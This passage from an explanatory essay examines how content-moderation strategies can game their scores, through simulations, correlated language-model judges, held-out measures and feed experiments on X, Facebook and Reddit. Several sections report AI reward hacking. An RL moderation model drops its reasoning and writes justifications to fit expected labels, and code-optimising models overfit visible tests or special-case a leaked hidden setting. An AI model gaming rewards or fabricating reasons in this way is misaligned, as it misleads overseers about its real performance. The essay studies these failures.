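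loss = [(actual − target) ÷ target]²

The targets for activity and engagement are their averages without moderation, while the target for harmfulness is well below its unmoderated level. The three losses have equal weight in the main results. A harmfulness loss of 0.462 means harmfulness was roughly 68% above its target.

Tessa and colleagues compared six moderators. One does nothing. Fixed removal takes down every post with a harmfulness above 0.7, and adaptive removal moves that threshold as total harmfulness changes. The proportional moderator matches the severity of the action to the severity of the post. The last two are controllers that use all three quantities. The predictive controller estimates the consequences of each possible action up to 50 steps ahead. The feedback controller calculates how much correction the platform needs from the size, duration and recent change of the total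 loss, then searches for actions that will provide it.

| Moderator | Harmfulness loss | Activity loss | Engagement loss | Total | Total with a surge of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.462 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.462 | 1.324 |
| Fixed removal | 0.000 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.645 | 1.263 |
| Adaptive removal | 0.000 | 0.312 | 0.276 | 0.589 | 1.267 |
| Proportional | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.161 | 0.315 | 1.241 |
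| Predictive controller | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.080 | 0.908 |
| Feedback controller | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.649 |

Fixed removal eliminated the harmfulness loss, but activity fell to roughly 58% below its target, and the total loss was higher than with no moderation at all. Measured on harmfulness alone, it would look like a complete success. Adaptive removal did only a little better, because it responds to the platform's state but still optimises for a single objective. The feedback controller allowed slightly too much harmfulness but lost far less activity.

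The claim that fixed removal was worse than doing nothing depends on the scenario and on how the total is calculated. During the surge, fixed removal had the slightly lower total. In the calm scenario, the two would be about level if harmfulness counted 1.4 times as much as each of the other quantities, and fixed removal would win with any higher weight. Activity and engagement also overlap, since a post that never appears reduces both. If the total counted only harmfulness and activity, fixed removal would score 0.340 and beat doing nothing.

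The effects of the moderator's actions are also assumptions. Tessa and colleagues based them on averages from studies of real platforms and used them as inputs to the simulation, so the simulation cannot test them.

| Action | Post's contribution to the platform | User's later harmfulness | User's later activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | unchanged | −10% | unchanged |
| Demotion | −75% | unchanged | unchanged |
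| Removal | −100% | −20% | −20% |
| Ban | −100% | no further posts | −100% |

Individual reactions vary around these averages and occasionally go the wrong way. The effects never wear off, so frequent offenders post less and less as their removals accumulate, which is a large part of why fixed removal loses so much activity. If a removal discouraged people for only a week, fixed removal would look considerably better. A warning has no downside in the simulation. The predictive controller took 71,566 actions per run, compared with 40,882 for fixed removal, and still lost little activity because it mostly chose mild ones. Real users might find so many interventions tiresome.

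The controllers also had two advantages over the methods they were compared with. They were designed to minimise the same loss used in the comparison, and they were given the probability of each effect. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that a real moderator would have to learn those probabilities. They don't claim to have found the best strategy, and they say the simulation can't be used to study polarisation because its users don't interact with one another.

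In one of their checks, bans made up a substantial share of the predictive controller's early actions when it planned no more than one step ahead, but largely disappeared when it planned 50 steps ahead. A ban removes a harmful post at once, but most of the loss comes later, in posts the user would have written. A platform that judges strategies by a two-week live experiment will miss much of that loss in the same way.

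Adding activity to the objective reduces the reward for lowering harmfulness by driving people away, but doesn't rule it out, because activity counts posts rather than people. A platform could lose half of its members and keep the same activity if the rest posted twice as much. The simulation also leaves out several other ways to game the score. Each post carries its true harmfulness, so there is no grader to mislead, and users cannot learn to phrase an insult politely or take a quarrel to another site. Tessa and colleagues did not test whether their controllers would exploit such openings.

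### Reward hacking in a moderation classifier

Researchers at Meta looked for gaming in a system that makes single decisions, and found it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to read a policy and a piece of content, reason step by step and decide whether the content broke the policy. In the simplest version, the reward depended on whether the verdict matched the correct label. During training, the written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to under 50, until the model produced little more than "true" or "false". Accuracy soon stopped improving.

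A second measure, the rate of factual errors in the explanations, also improved during training. But the explanations had become shorter and so contained fewer statements that could be wrong, and the researchers concluded that the model's grasp of the facts had not improved. They also found that the model increasingly wrote justifications to fit the expected label instead of reasoning from the content. Teaching the model with worked examples before reinforcement learning kept the explanations orderly, but more of them contained plausible claims with no basis in the content or the policy.

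Whether the short explanations count as gaming depends on what they are for. A platform that wants only correct verdicts loses nothing when the reasoning disappears, as long as the verdicts are just as good. But if people rely on the reasoning, for example to decide an appeal, a model that stops giving it becomes less useful without losing any reward. A model that invents a convincing justification is worse, because the reviewer may believe it.

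Liu, Lu and colleagues then used a reward that gave equal weight to the correct verdict, the required format, a suitable length and the quality of the reasoning, which a language model or human annotators judged against a list of criteria. They compared this reward with simpler ones on one of their tasks, using two small open models. The figures are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Reward | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
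|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Verdict, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Verdict, format, length and quality of reasoning | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Rewarding length alone helped one model and not the other. Also rewarding the judge's score for the reasoning helped both, which suggests that the missing reasoning had been making the verdicts less accurate. The confidence intervals for the first and last rows overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. During training, the reasoning score kept rising after the verdict score had levelled off. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was still learning the task, but the reasoning score would also rise if the model were learning what the judge scores highly. The F1 scores are better evidence, because a persuasive explanation cannot change the label that the researchers check the verdict against.

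That check is possible because people have already decided the right answers. Meta's policy staff and reviewers take months to produce a few thousand high-quality labels, but anyone can then compare a verdict with them. No such labels exist for hostility between groups.

### How far simulated users can stand in for people

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used simulation to test changes to a platform's design. Its minimal network had users played by a language model, who could post, repost and follow one another. Partisan echo chambers formed, a small elite gained most of the influence, and polarised voices spread further than moderate ones, even though the platform had no elaborate recommendation algorithm. The study then tested six proposed remedies, including chronological feeds and "bridging" algorithms, which promote posts likely to appeal across party lines. The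 improvements were modest, and some remedies made part of the problem worse. Chronological feeds distributed attention more evenly but amplified extreme content. A system that selected designs only by how evenly they distributed attention would have chosen the chronological feed without detecting this amplification.

The simulated users reproduced patterns observed on real platforms, which is some evidence that they are realistic. But many mechanisms can produce an echo chamber, and a model that produces one through the wrong mechanism may respond to a remedy quite differently from people. In a separate 2025 review of such simulations, Larooij and Törnberg found that researchers rarely validated them well, and that many relied on their own impression that the users' behaviour was believable.

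EvoCorps shows how much can depend on how researchers write the simulated users. Lin and colleagues gave their ordinary users personalities such as "thoughtful but impressionable". One user adapts his views to his friends' reactions to the news, and another tends to echo people who combine empathy with pragmatism. They describe the group as strongly influenced by perceived consensus and fond of summaries and clarifications, and they instruct the users to let other people's comments shape their emotions. These traits make the users unusually receptive to an amplifier, whose job is to create an impression of consensus. The experiment shows that people with these traits would be susceptible to such support, but not how many real people have them.

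Lin and colleagues admit that language models may be too compliant but argue, as they do for their grader, that every condition shares the bias. A shared bias can still distort the comparison, because the systems don't depend equally on persuading users. EvoCorps works by talking to users, while the takedown system works mainly by removing posts. If simulated users give in too easily, EvoCorps benefits more, which exaggerates the difference between the two systems. The same compliance also makes the attackers more effective, so the net error is hard to predict.

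The number of users can also be misleading. The 50 simulated users in the EvoCorps experiment had different biographies, but two small language models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote almost equal shares of their comments. A habit of either model therefore appears in the comments of dozens of users. Adding more simulated users would not average out that habit, whereas adding more independently recruited people might average out their individual quirks.

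Modelling users with simple equations avoids some of these problems. The users in the control-theoretic simulation have no personalities, but their average reactions come from studies of real people, and anyone can see and change each assumption. However, the users never talk to one another, so they cannot reach a consensus or come to resent each other.

Simulated users are more useful for finding a possible weakness in a score than for estimating how often it will matter. If a strategy lowers extremity among them by creating a false majority, the designers learn that their score can be lowered this way, even if real people would be harder to fool. A favourable result needs more support, because it may depend on how easily the simulated users are swayed. Lin and colleagues could test this with little extra work by running EvoCorps again with stubborn simulated users who know which accounts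 are automated.

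## What makes an outcome measure held out, and how to test with it

Even if Lin and colleagues repeated the EvoCorps experiment with stubborn simulated users, they would still measure the result with a language model's grades, and EvoCorps uses such grades to choose its actions. An independent check needs a held-out outcome measure, which is one that played no part in selecting the strategy. Even that may not be enough, because a held-out measure can make the same mistakes as the score used for selection.

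### Four conditions

A measure is a sound check on a moderation strategy if it meets four conditions:

1. Nobody used the measure to select the strategy.
2. The measure does not share the score's errors.
3. The cheap routes to a better score, such as bans and bland filler posts, do not improve the measure as well.
4. The measure bears on the outcome that the platform wants.

Tomorrow's temperature meets the first three conditions and would be useless.

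A measure can easily influence selection by accident. In Gallego's *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote small programs for graphics chips, and the system kept a new version whenever it ran faster under a set of visible test settings. Gallego then tested the final version once under a setting that had not been used in the search. Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster under the visible settings, 16 did not keep that gain under the new one, although nobody had told the models to cheat.

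Some of the successes were suspect too. The instructions for three tasks had accidentally disclosed the hidden setting, and the models had written special code for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran those tasks, that code disappeared. Under the hidden setting, one program fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times, though the overall pass rate hardly changed. A platform should likewise keep a survey's exact questions from the engineers and any AI systems that design the strategies.

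The table applies the conditions to five candidates, for a platform that wants less hostility between groups.

| Candidate | Unused in selection | Separate errors | Resists the cheap routes | Bears on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New posts, same grader | yes | no | no | no better than the score |
| New posts, second language model | yes | only partly | no | no better than the score |
| Survey of a fixed panel | yes | mostly | mostly | yes |
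| Behaviour off the platform | yes | yes | mostly | depends on the behaviour |
| Distortion of topics | yes | partly | exposes removals | no, it measures a cost |

### Why a second grader is a weak check

The same grader would probably repeat its errors on new posts, and a grader from another company may share many of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

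In the earlier example with 100 candidate strategies, the winner's score overstated its outcome by 1.77 on average. Suppose a second grader's errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.56 with the first grader's. The second grader would then overstate the winner's outcome by 0.56 × 1.77, or about 0.99, so comparing the two scores would reveal less than half of the first grader's overstatement. The correlation could be higher or lower for moderation strategies than for pairs of answers.

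Adding more graders helps less than one would expect. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

For the ten small judges in Hossain and colleagues' main test, r was 0.21 and the effective number was 3.5. Treating their votes as independent produced a significant difference between two systems in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper test found none. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

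Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and decision models, a different kind of automated judge, although it covers only two decision models. Hossain and colleagues did find a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open ones, but the small ones were right only about two thirds of the time.

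The provider also matters if the platform's moderator is a language model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model acting as judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given, and it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own provider. The paper advises checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers, but there are no known answers for hostility between groups.

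### Surveys and behaviour off the platform

Researchers can also survey people directly about what they think of the other side. Survey errors come from different sources, such as forgetfulness or a wish to seem tolerant. But moderation can still improve the survey results without changing opinions unless the researchers recruit their panel before the experiment and keep contacting everyone on it, including people who leave or lose their accounts. Surveying only the remaining users would repeat the error in the 100-commenter example, where banning 15 people lowered average extremity without changing anyone's mind. An outside organisation should ask the questions, since people who hide their opinions from a platform may also hide them in the platform's own survey.

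*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) illustrates why such a survey needs a control group. In this preregistered study, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking to a language model. About three quarters discussed the proposals with the model, while the rest talked about travel. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 after the policy conversations, which was statistically significant. But this change did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the rise may have had little to do with the subject of the conversation.

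A moderator would need even more effort to influence what people do off the platform. For example, researchers could record whether panel members accept an invitation to meet people from the other side. Accepting takes time and effort, so it may be more sincere than a survey answer, but its meaning is less clear. Someone may decline because they dislike the other side or because they have another appointment, so researchers will need many participants to average out unrelated reasons.

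### Topics lost through removals

Removing toxic posts can also remove subjects that people tend to discuss angrily. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this loss on 5 million political tweets by American users. They used a language model to convert each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for tweets with similar meanings. They then deleted all tweets with a toxicity score above a threshold and calculated how much the distribution of the embeddings had changed.

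Their measure is the Bhattacharyya distance. With only one dimension, where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation before the deletion and m₂ and s₂ are those afterwards, the formula is:

distance = (m₁ − m₂)² ÷ [4(s₁² + s₂²)] + ½ ln[(s₁² + s₂²) ÷ (2s₁s₂)]

The first part grows when the average meaning shifts, and the second when the spread of meanings changes. If neither changes, the distance is zero. The version for 768 dimensions also accounts for how the dimensions vary together.

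Deleting tweets with a Perspective score above 0.8 removed 3% of the sample and distorted the discussion about as much as deleting 4 of its 67 topics at random, which removed 6%. Deleting 3% of tweets at random had practically no effect. About 96% of the distortion came from the change in spread, as the remaining tweets were less varied. The removals fell most heavily on insults to politicians and tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter.

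Part of this change could be the loss of abusive language, so Habibi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the toxic tweets politely instead of deleting them. The tweets' average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and rewriting caused less distortion than deletion. Deletion must therefore have removed some content that did not depend on the abuse.

This measure would detect a strategy that lowers toxicity by deleting a subject, but it cannot show whether anyone became less hostile. A tool that made every post polite would do fairly well on both toxicity and distortion. Distortion is also not always bad, since removing a spam campaign causes it too. The calculation leaves out users' reactions, who might speak more freely once the abuse is gone or might leave.

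### A test with rising pressure

Comparing the current strategy with a new one shows whether the new one helps, but not whether optimising harder would help more or do harm. To test that, a platform can select several strategies under increasing optimisation pressure and apply the same held-out measure to each.

The researchers first fix the measure, the date of measurement, the smallest improvement that matters and the rule for deciding. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, did this in a study of AI systems that search for stock-trading strategies, and accepted in the written protocol that the study might find no measurable effect. Gençay judged the chosen strategies by their performance in a later period that the searches had not used. The system reported a winning strategy in all 16 searches that had no correction for luck. Yet performance in the later period was not distinguishable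 from zero in any group of searches, corrected or not.

Next, engineers might select strategies by running separate searches over 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates and keeping the winner of each. Keeping several winners at each level would be better, since a single one may be unusual. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested reward models this way in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The level at which the outcome stops improving depends on how much data trained the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons from a much larger model, which also supplied the gold-standard rating. The gain in that rating followed a simple rule, where K is the optimisation pressure measured as KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons:

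gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of K and log M)

Once K exceeds roughly log M, more pressure brings no gain and may do harm. More data raises the limit only slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper bound under which going from 1,000 to 100,000 relevant comparisons raises the largest possible gain by about 27%. A platform that has tested its strategies at low pressure should therefore test again before searching much harder and whenever it replaces the grader.

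The researchers then assign the winning strategies to random groups of new users, while another group keeps the current strategy over the same weeks. They recalculate the score on these users' posts because the original scores include the luck that helped those strategies win. If the new score shows no gain, the original gain was due to chance, and there is no real gain that gaming could explain.

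The researchers divide each difference from the control group by that group's standard deviation, which puts the score and the outcome on one scale. A gain of 2 points on a warmth question with a standard deviation of 25 is a standardised change of 0.08. Random noise in a measure increases its standard deviation and shrinks the standardised change, so the outcome doesn't have to rise as much as the score to count as a success. The direction of the changes and their intervals matter more than whether they reach the same height on the plot.

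### Reading the three patterns

The invented results below show the three main patterns. All figures are standardised improvements over the control group, and each outcome has a 95% interval of about ±0.07.

| Candidates compared | Score on new posts | Outcome improves | Outcome stays flat | Outcome worsens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
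| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

When both the score and the held-out outcome improve, the score is a useful guide up to the highest pressure tested. Some of the score's rise may still come from gaming, but a platform can reasonably adopt such a strategy if it reports the gain in the outcome and not the larger gain in the score.

In the last column, a light search helps but a heavy one does harm, so the platform should use the winner from 10 candidates and search no further. The score may still have been right about what it measured, despite the decline. A heavy search might reduce abuse while also silencing civil members of a minority, and the platform would then have to decide how much silencing to accept in return for less abuse.

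### What a flat outcome can mean

A flat outcome may be a sign of gaming, or the experiment may have missed an improvement. The interval around the estimate shows whether the experiment had enough people to detect one. With an estimate of 0.02 and an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, the researchers can rule out an improvement of 0.1. If they had surveyed only 200 people per group, the interval would run from −0.18 to 0.22, which is too wide to rule out that improvement.

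The measure may also be insensitive. Researchers can check this by adding a group that receives something already known to reduce hostility. If the survey doesn't detect that effect either, its flat result for the moderation strategy is uninformative. Sometimes a result is flat because there is no room for improvement. In two of Gallego's 16 failures, no rewrite could have been faster under the hidden setting because the original program already ran at the hardware's limit. A community whose members already rate each other at 95 out of 100 would pose the same problem.

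Hostility may also take longer to change than the experiment lasts, so researchers can keep the groups on their assigned strategies and repeat the survey after, say, three and six months. Sometimes the survey measures the wrong thing. A strategy that protects a few people from harassment may do nothing for the average user's feelings about another party, but a survey of the people who had been harassed would show the benefit.

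If the score rises on new posts and these checks rule out a worthwhile improvement in the outcome, the strategy has gamed the score. To find out how, the researchers can split the change in the score into composition and within-person parts, have the grader score reworded versions of the same posts, or ask users who have gone quiet what they think. Gallego examined all 16 failures in this way. Eleven programs favoured the visible settings at the expense of others, three relied on methods that suited only the visible data, and the other two were the harmless cases.

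### How many people a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level. To detect a standardised difference d between two equal groups, they need this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.04 requires about 9,800. Comparing each of the three winners in the table above with the control group would therefore require nearly 6,300 people in total to detect an effect of 0.1. An experiment with 200 people per group would miss a 0.1 effect about five times out of six.

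These are the numbers of people who must complete the final survey. If 30% drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 2,240 people per group instead of 1,570, and the calculation is still too optimistic if the strategy itself affects who drops out. If the researchers also ask the same questions before the experiment, and people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required number roughly in half.

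Conversation between users raises the required number again. People who argue in the same threads affect one another, so a platform may have to assign whole communities to a strategy. The required number then grows by the factor 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people surveyed per community and r is the correlation between their answers. With 50 people per community and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the 1,570 becomes about 5,400. The same expression appears in the formula for language-model judges because correlated answers provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers.

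### How reuse spoils a held-out measure

Such surveys are expensive, so a platform will want to reuse them. If it tests 20 useless strategies, each with a 5% chance of a false success, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests brings this chance below 5%, but detecting an effect of 0.1 then takes about 3,000 people per group.

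That correction works if the platform drew up the list of 20 strategies beforehand. More often, engineers will see that one strategy did poorly in the survey, change it and test it again on the same panel. The survey is then part of how they select a strategy, so the winner's result will overstate how well it works, for the same reason that the highest of many scores does. Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not treat their own benchmark as a target for optimisation.

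A search can game even a correction for luck if the correction operates inside the search. In Gençay's study, a strategy had to beat a threshold that rose with the number of candidates tried and with the spread of their scores. Adding a mediocre candidate increases the number but reduces the spread, and the spread has the greater effect. With 100 candidates already tried, one more average candidate lowers the threshold by about 0.4%. A search could therefore help a particular strategy pass by generating mediocre near-copies. Gençay proposes setting a minimum for the spread or never allowing the threshold to fall.

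Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) how badly reusing a holdout can mislead. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes, and labelled them by simulated coin toss, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. Half the records served as a holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label agreed in both halves, then combined the best 500 into a prediction rule. The rule appeared to be over 63% accurate, even on the holdout, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

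Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts software between the analyst and the holdout. For each question, the software compares the answers from the development data and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the development answer. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with a little random noise and uses up one of a fixed number of corrections. Suppose the threshold is about 0.04 and a strategy's success rate in the development data is 0.60. If the holdout rate is 0.58, the analyst sees 0.60 again and learns almost nothing about the holdout. If the holdout rate is 0.50, the analyst sees something like 0.51 and has one fewer correction left. When no corrections are left, the software stops answering.

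Thresholdout prevented the false success in the coin-toss experiment, but its formal guarantee can require a very large holdout. By the formula that Dwork and colleagues prove, a platform that wanted 100 answers accurate to within 0.1, with a budget of 10 corrections and 95% confidence, would need a holdout of about 14 million people. They used looser settings in their own experiment, which worked well there but did not meet the conditions for the guarantee.

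The main proof also assumes that the records are independent draws from a population that does not change. Platform data can violate both assumptions, because users influence one another and an election can shift opinions between two tests. Thresholdout protects only against overfitting to a particular sample. If a biased language model graded the holdout, Thresholdout would return accurate estimates of the biased grade, and a larger sample would not remove the bias.

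## What separate outcome measures have shown on real platforms

Researchers can rarely test moderation strategies this thoroughly on live platforms, because the companies control the feeds and the data. Some have worked around this with browser extensions that rearrange volunteers' feeds, and others have compared a company's published figures with evidence from other sources.

When a score improves but the outcome doesn't, the moderation strategy may have gamed the score. The platform can sometimes keep using that score after preventing that way of gaming it. But the score may instead have measured a real change that doesn't affect the outcome, in which case the platform needs a different score.

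### Demoting hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people feel warmer towards the other party when they see fewer hostile political posts. *Science* published the study in 2025 under another title. The participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and GPT-3.5 checked every political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds.

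The researchers ran two preregistered experiments in parallel. In one, which 727 people completed, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half. In the other, which 529 people completed, it added hostile posts. Both lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. The score is the language model's count of the hostile posts people saw. The separate outcome is people's warmth towards the other party's supporters, which they rated on the usual 100-point scale in a survey the day after the experiment.

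| Experiment | Hostile posts seen, against control | Warmth, against control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts demoted | −91% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Warmth, measured from people's own answers rather than by the model that labelled the posts, moved in the expected direction both times, which supports the score. But both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than two degrees. The score is also a poor predictor of how much warmth changes, since a 91% cut in exposure changed it about as much as a 23% increase did. One possible reason is that the extension drew the added posts from the 100 most hostile ones available.

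When participants were asked inside the feed, demotion produced a larger gain in warmth (3.24 degrees) and also reduced anger and sadness. Only the difference in warmth remained by the final survey, and nobody measured whether it lasted longer than a day. About three quarters of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

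The design left few opportunities for gaming. The extension banned nobody, and people didn't know their posts had been demoted, so they had no reason to leave or change their wording. Piccardi and colleagues also didn't search hundreds of rules for the one that lowered exposure most. If a platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, users could learn to phrase their hostility in ways the model missed, and the experiment can't show how much of the gain would then remain.

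### Redesigned feeds over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They chose three feed designs through a competition, added two of their own, and randomly assigned American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to one of the five or to an unchanged feed. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with a final sample of 9,386 people. Surveys at the start, just before the election and just before the inauguration measured affective polarisation, or dislike between political groups. The index combined the warmth gap with the gap in how comfortable people were having friends from each party.

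The table shows each design's effect compared with the unchanged feed. Survey effects are in standard deviations. A negative figure for experience means users had a worse experience, and a dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Design | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
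| Promote constructive posts and demote toxic ones | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add posts from credible news outlets | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

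In the researchers' preregistered analysis, which pooled all five designs, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would normally take more than 21,000 people per group, but the researchers needed fewer because they could compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. The warmth gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues compare with an average shift of 5.4 degrees in a meta-analysis of other attempts to reduce polarisation. Most of those attempts were single encounters whose lasting effects are doubtful, whereas a platform can run a feed design indefinitely.

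The redesigned feeds reduced the separate measure, but the evidence is fragile. The pooled result has a p-value of about 0.02, and because it was one of ten primary outcomes, it would not be significant if the significance level were divided by ten. The 1.5-degree change in the warmth gap is significant only at the 10% level. The decline in user experience, which combines questions such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world, would still be significant after the correction. The evidence that the new feeds reduced polarisation is therefore weaker than the evidence that they made the platforms slightly less pleasant.

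The index can also fall because people like their own party less. In this experiment, the estimated drop in warmth towards people's own party was about as large as the estimated rise in warmth towards the other party, although neither change was statistically significant by itself. A platform that wants to reduce hostility would count only the rise as progress.

The results don't show which design is best. The five polarisation estimates differ about as much as they would by chance alone, so the news design's narrow lead may be luck.

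The news design also shows that a plausible score can fail to track its outcome. The design was meant to make people better informed, and news made up as much as 15% of the resulting feeds. A platform that counted credible news items shown would have recorded a clear success, but participants became no measurably better at telling real headlines from false ones (an estimated change of −0.089 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero). The test had only five headlines per survey, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Across all the designs, there was also no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Trust in people generally, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

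The figures for time spent need more caution. Stray and colleagues report that the designs together cut active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but raised it by 0.32 on X. They conclude that a healthier feed need not hurt a platform's business. However, their supplementary results give nearly identical figures for the two designs that promote constructive posts alone, and the separate estimates for X in the table average only 0.13 minutes. The published totals for time may therefore describe two designs instead of five.

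The two designs that promote constructive posts relied on experimental classifiers from Perspective API, the service that Hartmann and colleagues judged unfit for its central role in research. An imperfect classifier can still support a useful strategy if nobody tries hard to exploit its errors, and here the researchers set the weights in advance.

Earlier experiments with Meta, during the 2020 election, were less successful. Researchers put feeds in chronological order, removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, and none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. A platform that used the share of like-minded posts as its polarisation score would have reported an improvement, but that share did not track affective polarisation, at least over the months of an election campaign.

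### Warmer feelings without more democratic attitudes

These studies used affective polarisation as the outcome, but many people care about it because they expect it to weaken support for democracy. For them, warmth towards the other party is itself a proxy score, and researchers can check whether it tracks democratic attitudes.

Voelkel and colleagues ran survey experiments with 8,385 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. They tested three methods already known to make Americans feel warmer towards the other party: correcting false beliefs about its supporters, asking people to think about a friend on the other side, and showing them politicians from opposing parties getting on well. All three reduced affective polarisation again, but they found no convincing evidence that any of them reduced support for undemocratic candidates or partisan violence, or willingness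 to put the party's interests ahead of democratic rules.

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood reached a similar conclusion in the same year by experimentally changing how people felt about the other party. The field experiments provide limited evidence that is consistent with this. When Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile posts, participants felt warmer towards the other party, but none of the seven other attitudes measured changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the estimated effect on support for partisan violence was a slight increase of 0.020 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.015 to 0.055. That interval rules out a fall as large as the one in polarisation, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

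Other treatments can shift anti-democratic attitudes, although very few people support political violence to begin with, which may leave little room for a reduction. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 treatments on about 32,000 Americans. Many made people less hostile to the other party, and several reduced support for undemocratic practices. The treatments that reduced hostility most introduced likeable people with different politics or stressed an identity that both sides shared. Support for undemocratic practices fell most when treatments corrected false beliefs about the other side's views or warned of democratic collapse.

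Anyone who chose among those treatments by warmth would therefore probably pick the wrong one for protecting democracy. People really did feel warmer, so this isn't gaming. Warmth is a reasonable measure of hostility between groups, but it is a poor measure of commitment to democratic rules, so a platform that wants that commitment has to measure it directly.

### Community Notes and its own estimates

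Community Notes lets users of X attach notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X, then called Twitter, at first displayed a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. On 28 February 2022 it switched to a bridging algorithm, which favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the switch, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

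The algorithm predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm learns all these quantities from past ratings. Positions run from negative to positive, and the predicted rating is higher when the rater's position and the note's have the same sign. If only one camp likes a note, the product of the two positions accounts for the approval, and the note's helpfulness stays low. The algorithm labels a note helpful when its helpfulness reaches 0.40.

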